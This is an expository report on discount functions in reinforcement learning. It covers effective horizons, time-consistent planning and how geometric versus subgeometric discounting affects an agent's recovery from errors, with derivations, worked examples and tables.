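# Discount functions, effective horizons and recovery from errors: geometric versus subgeometric discounting

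## What is a discount function, and how far ahead does it make an agent look?

In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward, a discount function weights each reward by when it arrives. The weights have a finite sum, so rewards beyond some distance into the future have almost no total weight. That distance is the agent's effective horizon. Under geometric discounting, the most common choice, each weight is the same fraction of the one before it, and the horizon stays the same length. Under subgeometric discounting, that fraction grows over time, and the horizon lengthens.

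The difference matters most when an agent makes mistakes. Suppose an error takes 200 steps to repair. An agent with a constant horizon loses the same share of its discounted future reward to that error at step 1,000,000 as at step 100, whereas the share shrinks towards zero for an agent whose horizon keeps growing. Marcus Hutter, Tor Lattimore and Jan Leike worked out much of this theory within general reinforcement learning, which studies agents in environments that they may only partly observe and where some harm may be irreversible.

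### Agents and environments

An agent and its environment interact in discrete steps. At step t the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and the data packets it sends over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy maps each history to an action, or to probabilities over actions. An environment maps each history and action to probabilities over the next percept. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. This loses little generality, because shifting and rescaling bounded rewards into that range doesn't change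 which policies are best.

The simplest environment is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines pulls one lever per step, and the chances of a payout depend only on which lever is pulled, not on earlier pulls. The gambler observes nothing besides the payout.

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the latest observation, or state, contains everything about the past that matters for the future. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes a diner who chooses between pizza and pasta every evening, prefers pizza, and dislikes eating the same dish twice in a row. The state is last night's dish, because earlier dinners don't affect how much the diner will enjoy tonight's. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) also has such states, but the agent receives only signals that depend on them. For example, a doctor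 sees a fever and a rash but not the infection, and has to reason from the whole record of symptoms.

An MDP or POMDP is weakly communicating if an agent can reach every state from every other, except for states that every policy eventually leaves for good. Leike's definition does not include this exception. In a town, for example, a driver can get to the station from anywhere, though one who circles the same block forever never arrives. Ergodicity is a stronger condition, under which every policy gets from any state to any other in finite expected time.

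A trap is a situation from which no later policy can regain the value lost by entering it. Losing an arm is an example, and *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) cites it as evidence that the real world is not ergodic.

### Why future reward needs weights

An agent that may run forever cannot just maximise its total reward, because the total may be infinite under good and bad policies alike. Maximising the average reward over a lifetime of m steps avoids this, but the designer often does not know m, and letting m grow without limit can fail too. In an example of Hutter's, an agent's only reward is (k − 1)/k, where k is the step at which it first takes a certain action. With a lifetime of m steps, it does best to act at step m. The agent therefore waits longer as m grows, and in the limit it waits forever and earns nothing, although it could have earned a reward arbitrarily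 close to 1.

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced discounted utility in 1937, and both economics and computer science still use it. Here, a discount function gives the reward at each time step t a non-negative weight γ_t, and the weights have a finite sum. Each weight depends on when the reward arrives, not on the agent's current age, so the agent's later preferences over plans agree with its earlier ones.

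Geometric discounting sets γ_t = γ^t for a fixed discount factor γ below 1. Lattimore and Hutter mention that this can be interpreted as a fixed rate of interest, or as an agent that dies with probability 1 − γ at every step and cares about nothing after its death. With γ = 0.99, such an agent can expect to live another 100 steps, however many it has already survived.

Lattimore and Hutter report the argument that a discount function is unnecessary because the environment can itself make delayed rewards smaller, which would express any preference about timing without a separate set of weights. This approach only works in environments whose expected rewards shrink fast enough for the total to exist. A discount function removes that restriction and gives the designer explicit control over how short-sighted the agent is.

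### Value and the effective horizon

The remaining weight at step t is the sum of all weights from that step on:

Γ_t = γ_t + γ_(t+1) + γ_(t+2) + …

The value of a policy, given the history so far, is the discounted reward it can expect from now on, divided by the remaining weight:

V = (1/Γ_t) · E(γ_t r_t + γ_(t+1) r_(t+1) + γ_(t+2) r_(t+2) + …)

Here r_k is the reward at step k and E is the expected value. The weights shrink towards zero, so without the division every policy would have a value close to zero once the agent is old. With it, a policy that earns reward 1 at every step has value 1 at any age, and a policy that earns nothing has value 0. The optimal value V* is the largest value that any policy can reach from the present history. Leike notes that every environment has a policy that attains it, provided that rewards are bounded, the weights have a finite sum and the agent has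 finitely many possible actions and percepts.

In a deterministic setting, the value can also be written recursively, as (γ_t/Γ_t) times the present reward plus (Γ_(t+1)/Γ_t) times the value at the next step. These two factors add to 1, so the value is a weighted average of the present reward and the next step's value. Under geometric discounting, the factors are 1 − γ and γ at every step. Under any other discount function, they can change with t, and then the best action in an MDP may depend on the agent's age as well as on the state. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), which treats reinforcement learning with general discount functions, concludes that the state must explicitly include the passage of time.

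The effective horizon H_t(ε) is the smallest number of steps k for which

Γ_(t+k)/Γ_t < ε.

In words, less than a fraction ε of the remaining weight lies k or more steps ahead. Since rewards never exceed 1, rewards from those steps can change the value by less than ε. Two policies that behave identically for H_t(ε) steps therefore have values within ε of each other, whatever they do afterwards. An agent that plans that far and ignores the rest loses almost no value under its own discount function. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses the same construction for a geometric discount, replacing the infinite sum of future rewards with a finite one, with an error of at most the chosen tolerance.

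Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, require the share to be less than ε, as above, while Leike's thesis also allows it to equal ε. This difference changes the horizon by at most one step for the discounts below.

Hutter uses two quantities related to H_t(ε). His effective horizon is the half-weight horizon, the number of steps until at most half of the remaining weight is left. His quasi-horizon is the ratio Γ_t/γ_t, the number of steps the remaining weight would last if every step had the same weight as the present one. The present reward's share of the remaining weight is the inverse of this ratio, so with a quasi-horizon of 100, the present reward has one hundredth of the weight in the value the agent maximises.

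### Deriving the horizons

For each discount function, we find Γ_t, set Γ_(t+k)/Γ_t equal to ε and solve for k. We write L for ln(1/ε), which is about 4.605 when ε is 0.01.

For the geometric discount, the remaining weight at age t is Γ_t = γ^t/(1 − γ), so the ratio Γ_(t+k)/Γ_t = γ^k does not depend on t. Solving γ^k = ε gives k = ln(1/ε)/ln(1/γ), rounded up to a whole number. For ε = 0.01, this is 459 steps when γ = 0.99 and 4,603 when γ = 0.999. The half-weight horizon, where ε = 0.5, is much shorter. At γ = 0.95 it is 14 steps, and Hutter remarks that an agent with this discount factor will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. He adds that for any horizon, some task needs a longer one, since looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but hopeless for chess.

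The square-root discount is γ_t = e^(−√t)/√t. Its sum has no neat closed form, but the weights change slowly enough for an integral to replace it, and the integral of e^(−√x)/√x from t to infinity is exactly 2e^(−√t). Hence Γ_t ≈ 2e^(−√t), and

Γ_(t+k)/Γ_t ≈ e^(−(√(t+k) − √t)).

This equals ε when √(t+k) = √t + L. Squaring both sides and subtracting t leaves

H_t(ε) ≈ 2√t · L + L², or 2√t ln(1/ε) + (ln ε)².

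Leike and colleagues omit the factor 2 from the first term of the formula, as does Leike's thesis. A check at t = 10,000 and ε = 0.01 shows that the factor belongs there. The printed formula gives 482 steps, after which about 9 per cent of the weight remaining at time t is still to come. The corrected formula gives 942 steps and leaves 1 per cent. The error doesn't affect their argument, which uses only the √t growth rate that both versions share.

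For the quadratic discount γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), the remaining weight is exactly Γ_t = 1/t, because each weight equals 1/t − 1/(t+1) and every term in the sum except the first cancels. The share left after k steps is t/(t+k), which falls to ε at k = (1/ε − 1)t. For ε = 0.01 this is 99t steps, or 99t + 1 if the share must be strictly below ε. The half-weight horizon is t, so at step 1,000 half of the remaining weight falls within the next 1,000 steps.

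Power discounts, γ_t = t^(−β) with β above 1, generalise this. Replacing the sum by an integral again gives Γ_t ≈ t^(1−β)/(β − 1), so the share left after k steps is about (t/(t+k))^(β−1). The horizon is therefore about (ε^(−1/(β−1)) − 1)t, which is proportional to the agent's age for every β. With ε = 0.01, the constant of proportionality is 9 for β = 3, 99 for β = 2 and 9,999 for β = 1.5.

As β approaches 1, the weights approach the harmonic series 1/t, which cannot serve as a discount function because its sum is infinite. The near-harmonic discount γ_t = 1/(t ln² t) falls just fast enough to have a finite sum, though it is undefined at t = 1, where the designer has to pick another weight. Approximating the sum by an integral gives Γ_t ≈ 1/ln t, so the share left after k steps is about ln t/ln(t+k). Setting this equal to ε gives t + k = t^(1/ε), so the horizon is about t^(1/ε) − t. This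 is roughly t² for the half-weight horizon (ε = 1/2) and t^100 for ε = 0.01.

| Discount function | γ_t | Γ_t | H_t(ε), with L = ln(1/ε) | Quasi-horizon Γ_t/γ_t | Growth with age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ^t | γ^t/(1 − γ) | L/ln(1/γ), rounded up | 1/(1 − γ) | constant |
| Square-root | e^(−√t)/√t | ≈ 2e^(−√t) | ≈ 2L√t + L² | ≈ 2√t | sublinear |
| Quadratic | 1/(t(t+1)) | 1/t | ≈ (1/ε − 1)t | t + 1 | linear |
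| Power, β > 1 | t^(−β) | ≈ t^(1−β)/(β − 1) | ≈ (ε^(−1/(β−1)) − 1)t | ≈ t/(β − 1) | linear |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(t ln² t) | ≈ 1/ln t | ≈ t^(1/ε) − t | ≈ t ln t | faster than linear |

In numbers, the distance within which 99 per cent of the remaining weight lies is as follows.

| H_t(0.01) | t = 100 | t = 10,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 459 | 459 | 459 |
| Square-root | about 113 | about 942 | about 9,232 |
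| Power, β = 3 | about 900 | about 90,000 | about 9 million |
| Quadratic | about 9,900 | about 990,000 | about 99 million |
| Near-harmonic | about 10^200 | about 10^400 | about 10^600 |

### Reading the table

A growing horizon can still be short. At step 100 the square-root agent looks ahead only a quarter as far as the geometric agent with γ = 0.99, and it does not catch up until about step 2,260. As a share of the steps the agent has lived, its horizon falls from slightly more than 100 per cent at t = 100 to less than 1 per cent at t = 1,000,000. This growth is sublinear, meaning that H_t(ε)/t tends to zero even though H_t(ε) itself has no upper limit. Other weights of the form e^(−t^a), with a between 0 and 1, give horizons that grow roughly in proportion to t^(1−a), so a designer can choose sublinear growth that is as slow or as close to linear as desired.

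Linear growth is intuitively appealing. Hutter observes that people of age k years seldom plan their lives for more than perhaps the next k years, which is about how an agent with a power discount behaves. He also likes that nobody has to choose a time-scale for the agent in advance, and *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends power discounting for the same reason. This is only partly true, because although a power discount needs no fixed number of steps, someone must still choose β, and the figures above show how much the horizon depends on it.

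For the near-harmonic discount, the length of the horizon depends heavily on how it is measured. At step 100, the quasi-horizon is about 460 steps, the half-weight horizon is about 9,900, and H_t(0.01) is more steps than a physical agent could take. The measures differ this much because a large part of the weight lies in a long, thin tail, and the weight of the present step reveals little about where the rest lies. For a geometric discount with γ = 0.99, the three horizons are 100, 69 and 459 steps, all within a factor of ten of one another. In the near-harmonic case, all three measures grow faster than linearly, so the discount's classification is the same under each, but only the half-weight horizon (ε = 1/2) grows like t².

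Horizons can also shrink. If an agent has a fixed lifetime of m equally weighted steps, its horizon H_t(0.01) is about 99 per cent of the steps it has left, falling to a single step at the end. Horizons can shrink without a fixed end date too, if the weights fall faster than any geometric sequence. With γ_t = e^(−t²), the present step holds more than 99 per cent of the remaining weight from t = 2 on, so the horizon is one step.

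### What "subgeometric" means

A discount function is subgeometric if the ratio of successive weights, γ_(t+1)/γ_t, tends to 1. The square-root, quadratic, power and near-harmonic discounts are all subgeometric. The table of discount functions in Leike's thesis uses "subgeometric" only for the function e^(−√t)/√t and lists power discounts separately. This report calls that function the square-root discount and uses "subgeometric" for the whole class.

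If the ratio tends to 1, the effective horizon grows without bound. For any number N, the next N weights are all nearly equal to the present weight γ_t once t is large enough, so the total remaining weight is at least about Nγ_t. For any fixed n, the next n steps hold about nγ_t, which is at most about n/N of that total. Because N can be as large as one likes, this share tends to zero as t grows, so the effective horizon eventually exceeds n.

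For a geometric agent, the ratio is always γ. For the square-root discount, it is about 0.947 at step 100, 0.995 at step 10,000 and 0.9995 at step 1,000,000. From one step to the next, an agent with this discount therefore weighs the future like a geometric agent whose discount factor gradually rises towards 1 as it ages.

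## Can an agent's horizon grow without the agent going back on its plans?

An agent's horizon can grow without any change of plans if the weight it gives a reward depends on the date the reward arrives. Many models in economics and psychology instead use the delay, the number of steps between the present and the reward. Because a reward's delay shrinks as time passes while its date stays fixed, an agent that discounts by delay may change how it ranks two rewards.

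### Delays and dates

Psychologists use hyperbolic discounting to describe human choices, and one form of it gives a reward the weight 1/(1 + delay). An agent with these weights that is offered a reward of 1 now or 1.5 one step later compares 1 with 1.5/2 = 0.75 and takes the smaller reward. If the same rewards are 10 and 11 steps away, it compares 1/11 ≈ 0.091 with 1.5/12 = 0.125 and prefers the larger one. If it plans at step 0 to wait for the larger reward, it still agrees with the plan at step 8, is indifferent at step 9, and takes the smaller reward at step 10, although it has learned nothing new about either reward. Many people show the same pattern, preferring $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but $20 now to $50 in three weeks.

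The quadratic discount γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)) assigns each weight to a fixed time step. A reward of 1 at step 10 has the weighted value 1/110 ≈ 0.0091, and a reward of 1.5 at step 11 has 1.5/132 ≈ 0.0114. These values are the same at every step before the choice. Dividing both by the remaining weight doesn't change their order, so the larger reward stays ahead.

This agent becomes more patient with age. At step 1 it prefers a reward of 1 immediately to 1.5 one step later, because 1/2 exceeds 1.5/6. From step 5 on, it would wait for the larger reward. But at step 1 it already wants to wait if it faces this choice at step 10, so its preference about that choice doesn't change when step 10 arrives.

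### The condition for consistency

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, let an agent use a new list of weights at every step and ask when its plans remain the same in every environment. They prove that this happens exactly when the weights used at any later step k are a positive multiple of the original ones. In symbols, if d(k, t) is the weight that the agent at step k gives to reward at step t, there must be a positive number α_k such that

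d(k, t) = α_k · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

The condition is sufficient because multiplying all weights by the same positive number multiplies the value of every policy by that number, so their ranking stays the same. To see why it is necessary, suppose the relative weights of two dates differ between step 1 and step k. Then we can choose a reward for each date so that the agent prefers the first at step 1 and the second at step k. In an environment that offers only this choice, the agent reverses its plan.

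The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only consistent way to discount by delay. His proof used continuous time, but the result for discrete steps follows from the condition above. If d(n) is the weight of a reward n steps away, then after one step the weight of a reward that was n + 1 steps away changes from d(n+1) to d(n). Consistency requires d(n) = α · d(n+1) with the same α for every n. Each weight is then 1/α times the one before, which is geometric discounting.

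A date-based discount function satisfies the condition automatically, with every α_k equal to 1. Its horizon can stay constant, grow or shrink. For example, an agent with a fixed lifetime has a shrinking horizon, but its plans remain consistent.

### Raising the discount factor

Under subgeometric discounting, the ratio of successive weights rises towards 1. An agent that instead adopts a higher discount factor at each step and applies it to its whole future makes inconsistent plans. Suppose it uses a factor of 0.6 at step 1 and 0.9 from step 2 on, and can have either a reward of 1 at step 5 or a reward of 1.5 at step 6. At step 1, it discounts the extra step of waiting by a factor of 0.6, so the larger reward is worth 0.9 times as much as the smaller one, and it plans to take the smaller. At step 5, it discounts the same step by a factor of 0.9, so the larger reward is worth 1.35 times as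 much, and it waits.

Now suppose the agent has a single list of weights, with a ratio of 0.6 between steps 1 and 2 and 0.9 between all later steps. At step 1 it already applies 0.9 to the interval between steps 5 and 6, so it plans to wait and later does.

Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, give an example of an agent that goes back on its plan because its discount factor falls. The agent can have a reward of 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. At step 0 its discount factor is 0.95 and it prefers the larger reward, which has a discounted value of 89.6, compared with 85.7 for the smaller one. At step 1 its discount factor is 0.75 and it prefers the smaller reward, by 56.3 to 46.4.

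### Playing against later selves

An agent that ignores its own inconsistency can do very badly. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can stop at any step for a single reward of 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The agent values rewards at the current and next steps equally and ignores all later ones. At each step it plans to stop at the next, where the reward is slightly larger, so it never stops and earns nothing. A geometric agent with γ = 0.9 plans to stop at the third step, where the discounted reward is largest, and does so.

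Small inconsistencies do less harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that the value the first self can lose through later changes of plan is at most the accumulated differences between the weights used at different steps, plus an arbitrarily small error. Rounding errors in a consistent discount are therefore harmless. But small differences can add up over many steps, and they construct a case where the loss nearly reaches the bound.

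If an agent knows how its weights will change, it can treat its later selves as other players in a game. Each self chooses the action at one step and judges the outcome by its own weights. A policy is a subgame perfect equilibrium if, whatever has happened so far, no self can gain by changing only its own action.

For example, suppose the first self gives weights 2, 1 and 2 to rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3, while the second self gives weights 3 and 1 to rewards at steps 2 and 3. The first self can end the game with a reward of 4, which it values at 8. If it continues, it receives 1, and the second self chooses between rewards of 3 then 0 and rewards of 1 then 3. Counting the initial 1, the first self values these outcomes at 5 and 9. The second self values its two options at 9 and 6, so it chooses 3 then 0. An agent that ignores this conflict continues because it expects the outcome the first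 self values at 9, but it gets the one valued at 5. An agent that foresees the second self's choice ends the game and gets the outcome valued at 8.

Equilibrium play can lead to an action that no agent with a constant discount factor would choose in the same position. Gan and colleagues give an example in which the first self has a discount factor of 0.1 and all later selves have 0.8. With a constant factor of 0.1, the agent would stay in its starting state. With 0.8, it would move to a second state, earning nothing on the way. Because the first self knows its successor would make this unpaid move, it takes a reward of 4 and enters a third state, which pays 3 at every step forever.

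Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium always exists under their assumptions, but there may be several. The procrastinating agent has two. In one, its selves stop at every odd step, which yields 1/2, and in the other they stop at every even step, which yields 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter see the problem of choosing between equilibria as another reason to use consistent discounts, for which the equilibrium has the same value as the ordinary optimal policy.

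Finding an equilibrium can also take a lot of computation. Gan and colleagues work backwards from the step after which all selves follow the same policy. Such a step exists if the discount factor converges to a value at which no two genuinely different policies tie for best. But deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, meaning that in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. The problem is this hard even if the factor changes only once, up or down, because a few digits can specify a change an enormous number of steps away. With a constant factor, computing an optimal policy takes only polynomial time.

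A simpler method can find approximate equilibria, in which no self can gain more than a small ε by deviating. It picks a time after which the discount factor barely changes, treats the factor as constant from then on, and works backwards from that time. Gan and colleagues' guarantee for this method assumes that the factor's limit is below 1 by a known amount. If the factor rises to 1, as it must for the horizon to grow without bound, a slower algorithm is needed.

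### What the clock costs

With date-based weights, an agent may need different actions for the same state at different ages, as in the choice between 1 and 1.5.

Planning is also harder. Standard methods for endless tasks repeatedly update their estimates of future value, and each update multiplies the error by at most the discount factor. *Decoupling Time and Risk* points out that this guarantee fails when the ratio of successive weights tends to 1. Its method plans backwards from the end for tasks with a known final step, and caps the ratio below 1 for endless tasks. With this cap, a subgeometric discount becomes geometric from some step on, and its horizon stops growing.

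The designer must also decide when the clock starts. Under geometric discounting, this has no effect on the agent's choices, because shifting the clock by s steps multiplies every weight by the same factor, γ^s. Under the quadratic discount, the present reward has half of the remaining weight when the clock reads 1 and about a thousandth when it reads 1,000, so two otherwise identical robots may act differently in the same situation if their clocks differ. Resetting the clock can also bring the reversal back. An agent that planned to wait for the reward of 1.5 at step 11 will take the reward of 1 at step 10 if someone resets its clock to 1 at step 10.

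### Experiments with general discounts

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, compared geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting in a small simulation. Their agent knew the environment exactly and planned by Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions by simulating many possible continuations. At each step it could collect a reward of 4 or choose an action that gave no reward until its sixth use in a row, which gave 1,000. Over 200 steps, an agent that always collected the small reward earned 792 in total, and one that always worked towards the large reward earned 33,000.

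The geometric agent collected the small reward for discount factors up to 0.4, wavered at 0.5, and worked towards the large reward from 0.6 on. It never departed from the action it had planned one step earlier. The hyperbolic agent used weights 1/(1 + κ · delay), with κ between 1 and 3. At κ = 1.8, it planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then start on the large one, so it never started. The agent with the power discount t^(−1.01) took only small rewards for about 100 steps, then alternated, and finally worked only towards the large reward. It earned 15,412 and never departed from its plans.

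This behaviour resembles what the theory predicts, but the published formulas do not explain the hyperbolic and power results. Even at κ = 3, a reward of 1,000 five steps away has a discounted value of 62.5. The hyperbolic planner looked ten steps ahead, and ten small rewards are worth only 40 even without discounting, so an exact planner would have pursued the large reward at every κ tested. Under the power discount, the large reward is worth about 164 from the first step, whereas the seven small rewards within that planner's reach are worth at most 28. The search procedure or a difference between the code and the formula is a more likely cause of the early impatience than the short effective horizon to which Lamont and colleagues attribute it.

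A larger experiment in *Decoupling Time and Risk* compares two agents that use the same hyperbolic formula on 50 Atari video games. The consistent agent measures time from the start of the game, so the weight it gives each date stays fixed. The inconsistent agent restarts the formula at every decision. After 40 million frames of training, the consistent agent did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18 per cent and a mean of 40 per cent over three runs per game. It kept a considerable advantage over an inconsistent agent that could also observe the time, which suggests that access to the clock was not the main reason. Because all the agents in this comparison discount hyperbolically, it does not show whether hyperbolic weights work better than geometric ones.

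### Discounting as a risk of termination

Just as geometric discounting can represent a constant risk of death, other discount functions can represent a risk that changes with age. Suppose that at step t the agent faces a probability h_t, called the hazard rate, of terminating before the next step. If the weights are proportional to the probability of surviving to each date, then

γ_(t+1)/γ_t = 1 − h_t.

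If the risk falls towards zero with age, the ratio tends to 1 and the horizon grows without bound. The quadratic discount corresponds to a risk of h_t = 2/(t + 2), which is about 17 per cent at step 10 and 0.2 per cent at step 1,000. The quasi-horizon Γ_t/γ_t is then the number of steps the agent can expect to have left, counting the present one. For the quadratic discount this is t + 1, so an agent at step 1,000 can expect 1,001 steps. The risk must not fall so fast that the sum of the weights is infinite, as it is with h_t = 1/(t + 1), which makes the weights proportional to 1/t.

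Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, establish a similar equivalence between learning in tasks that end after a random number of steps and learning with a general discount function. Time in these tasks can naturally be measured from the start of each episode, whereas an agent with one continuous life has no such natural starting point.

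Human mortality would make a person's horizon shrink with age. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) models the risk of death as small in early adulthood and then rising exponentially. It also notes that discount rates based on mortality alone would be 10 to 100 times lower than those measured in people and animals. A falling risk, which would make the horizon grow, fits a machine better than a person if most of the machine's faults appear early.

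*On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) shows that uncertainty about the size of a constant hazard can lead to hyperbolic rather than geometric discounting. The weight at each delay is an average of the survival probabilities under all the possible hazards. At long delays, the high hazards contribute almost nothing to this average, so it depends mostly on the low ones and the weights fall more slowly. If the possible hazards follow a gamma distribution with mean λ and shape n, Tannira and Bettencourt give the average as (1 + λ · delay/n)^(−n). For λ = n = 1, this is the 1/(1 + delay) of the reversal example.

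Uncertainty about the hazard causes the reversal only if the agent returns to its original beliefs at every step. An agent that updates its beliefs treats its survival as evidence that its hazard is low. After ten steps, Bayes' rule gives it a probability of 11/12 of surviving one more step, so it compares a reward of 1 now with 1.5 × 11/12 = 1.375 and waits, as it had planned. Such an agent in effect discounts by date. If n is greater than 1, its weights have a finite sum and its horizon eventually grows in proportion to its age, even though the true hazard never changes.

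## Why is recovery from an error harder with a constant horizon than with a growing one?

The loss from an error depends on how much of the agent's remaining discount weight falls on the time needed to repair it. With a constant horizon, this share stays the same as the agent ages, but with a growing horizon it shrinks unless repairs also take longer.

### An error that takes 100 steps to repair

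Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step until it makes an error at step t − 1. It then earns nothing for D steps, from step t to step t + D − 1, and 1 at every step after that. Without the error, its value at step t would be 1. With the error, only the weights from step t + D on contribute, so the agent loses the share

1 − Γ_(t+D)/Γ_t.

The loss under the geometric discount is 1 − γ^D, which does not depend on t. It is D/(t + D) under the quadratic discount and about 1 − e^(−(√(t+D) − √t)) under the square-root discount. For D = 100 the losses are as follows.

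| Share of value lost to a 100-step repair | t = 100 | t = 10,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Square-root | 98% | 39% | 5% |
| Power, β = 3 | 75% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Quadratic | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Near-harmonic | 13% | 0.1% | 0.0007% |

At step 100 the square-root agent loses more than the geometric one because its horizon is still shorter. The order reverses at about step 2,400. The undiscounted loss is 100 units of reward in every cell of the table, so older agents repair the error no faster than younger ones. The square-root agent loses less as it ages only because more of its discount weight falls after the repair.

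For an agent with a fixed lifetime, the share of remaining value lost to a repair rises with age. If the agent has 1,000 equally weighted steps, a 100-step repair takes up 10 per cent of the remaining value at step 1, and all of it once only 100 steps remain.

A constant horizon can also stop an agent from ever making a repair. Suppose a damaged agent still earns 1/2 per step and can begin a 100-step repair whenever it likes, earning nothing during the repair and 1 per step afterwards. If it begins at step t instead of step t + 1, it gives up 1/2 at step t and gains 1 at step t + 100. Beginning now is better than waiting one more step only if γ_(t+100) is more than half of γ_t. With γ = 0.99, it is 37 per cent of γ_t at every step, so the geometric agent never begins the repair and forever earns half of what it could. The quadratic agent begins the repair at step 241 and the square-root agent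 at about step 5,300.

### The recoverability assumption

Leike and colleagues express the idea as a condition on the optimal value V*. An environment satisfies their recoverability assumption if

sup_π | E^(π*)[V*(h_t)] − E^π[V*(h_t)] | → 0 as t → ∞.

Here h_t is the history before step t, and π* is the policy that maximises discounted reward. The first expectation is for an agent that has followed π* from the beginning. The second is for an agent that has followed some other policy π for t − 1 steps and now switches to the best continuation. The symbol sup_π means the largest difference that any π can produce. Under the assumption, once t is large, an agent with even the worst possible past can do almost as well from step t on as one that has always followed π*.

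The worst policy can differ for each t. In the 100-step example, it behaves perfectly until step t − 1 and then makes the error, so the whole repair comes after step t. The difference in the formula is then 1 − Γ_(t+100)/Γ_t, so the environment satisfies the assumption under the square-root discount and violates it under the geometric one. The geometric discount violates it because a new error reduces the value by 63 per cent however late it occurs. Each individual error still does the geometric agent no lasting harm. For example, the repair of an error at step 5 is complete by step 106.

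The absolute value matters because some policies leave the agent with a higher optimal value than π* does. If the geometric agent in the repair example starts out damaged, π* never repairs the damage and the optimal value stays at 1/2. A policy that repaired it at the start would raise the optimal value to 1.

Recoverability does not measure how well the agent does. If every policy ends with zero reward forever, the assumption holds because the agent's earlier actions make no difference. An avoidable trap violates the assumption under any discount function if the value lost in the trap does not shrink with age.

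Leike and colleagues contrast the recoverability assumption with ergodicity. Recoverability requires only that the best continuation recovers the lost value, whereas in an ergodic MDP every policy eventually returns to every state. The damaged agent's environment is not ergodic, because the agent can choose never to repair the damage, but a growing horizon still makes it recoverable.

An ergodic environment can also violate the assumption. For example, a machine might earn 1 per step while it works and nothing while it is broken. A working machine has a 1 per cent chance of breaking at each step if the agent services it and a 50 per cent chance if the agent neglects it. A broken machine has a 1 per cent chance of restarting at each step, whatever the agent does. The machine keeps breaking and restarting under every policy, so the environment is ergodic. With γ = 0.99, the optimal value is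 about 0.34 higher when the machine is working than when it is broken. After long servicing, the machine works half of the time, and after long neglect, only 2 per cent of the time. Neglect therefore lowers the expected optimal value by about 0.16, and this difference does not shrink as the agent ages.

### Copying a better-placed agent with a delay

If an MDP has finitely many states and the discount weights never increase from one step to the next, a growing horizon is enough for recovery. To see why, compare two agents at step t, one in a good state and one in a bad state. The second agent can travel to the good state in τ steps, where τ may be random, and then copy the first agent's optimal policy. Because the MDP's transition probabilities don't depend on the time step, the second agent then has the same chance of each sequence of rewards as the first, but the rewards arrive τ steps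 later.

Let x_0, x_1, x_2 and so on be these rewards. The first agent gives x_j the weight γ_(t+j), and the second gives it γ_(t+τ+j). Ignoring any reward that the second agent collects on the way, the delay costs it

(γ_t − γ_(t+τ)) x_0 + (γ_(t+1) − γ_(t+τ+1)) x_1 + …

None of the differences in brackets is negative, because the weights never increase, and no reward exceeds 1. The cost is therefore at most the sum of the differences, which is Γ_t − Γ_(t+τ). Dividing by Γ_t and averaging over τ gives

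V*(good) − V*(bad) ≤ E[1 − Γ_(t+τ)/Γ_t].

The 100-step example reaches this bound exactly.

A simpler bound follows from the fact that each of the τ weights from step t on is at most γ_t. If D is the expected value of τ, then

V*(good) − V*(bad) ≤ D · γ_t/Γ_t.

The loss is at most the expected recovery time divided by the quasi-horizon Γ_t/γ_t. For D = 100 and the square-root discount, this bound is 50 per cent at step 10,000, where the true loss in the example is 39 per cent. At step 1,000,000 the bound is 5 per cent, and the true loss is nearly the same.

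The bound tends to zero if H_t(ε) grows without limit for every ε below 1. H_t(ε) then eventually exceeds one step, so Γ_(t+1)/Γ_t is at least ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily close to 1, the present step's share γ_t/Γ_t tends to zero. Hutter proves that this share tends to zero exactly when Γ_(t+Δ)/Γ_t tends to 1 for every fixed number of steps Δ, so the share of the next 100 or million steps also tends to zero.

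This condition covers slightly more than the subgeometric discounts. Hutter gives the example γ_t = 4^(−⌈log₂ t⌉), whose weights stay constant between powers of two and fall to a quarter of their previous value just after each one, so the ratio of successive weights does not tend to 1. The present step's share still tends to zero, so the agent can recover.

The argument also needs an upper limit on D. In a finite MDP where an agent can reach every state from every other, even an agent that acts at random reaches any given state in a finite expected time. There are only finitely many pairs of states, so the longest recovery time is finite. A weakly communicating MDP may also have states that every policy eventually leaves for good. These make no difference in the limit, because the probability of still being in one of them at step t tends to zero under every policy.

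Under geometric discounting, the same argument gives the bound E[1 − γ^τ], which is at most 1 − γ^D by Jensen's inequality because γ^τ is a convex function of τ. This bound stays fixed as the agent ages. A better proof could not lower it, because the loss in the 100-step example is exactly 1 − γ^D.

Leike applies similar reasoning to deliberate exploration. In an ergodic finite MDP, an agent can explore the whole environment to a given level of confidence in a fixed number of steps. If its horizon grows, it can restart this exploration from scratch at a late age and lose only a vanishing share of its value.

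### Weights that rise and fall

The assumption that the weights never increase is necessary. Leike and colleagues omit it when they remark that a growing horizon makes weakly communicating environments recoverable, but they add it later in the same paper for their regret result.

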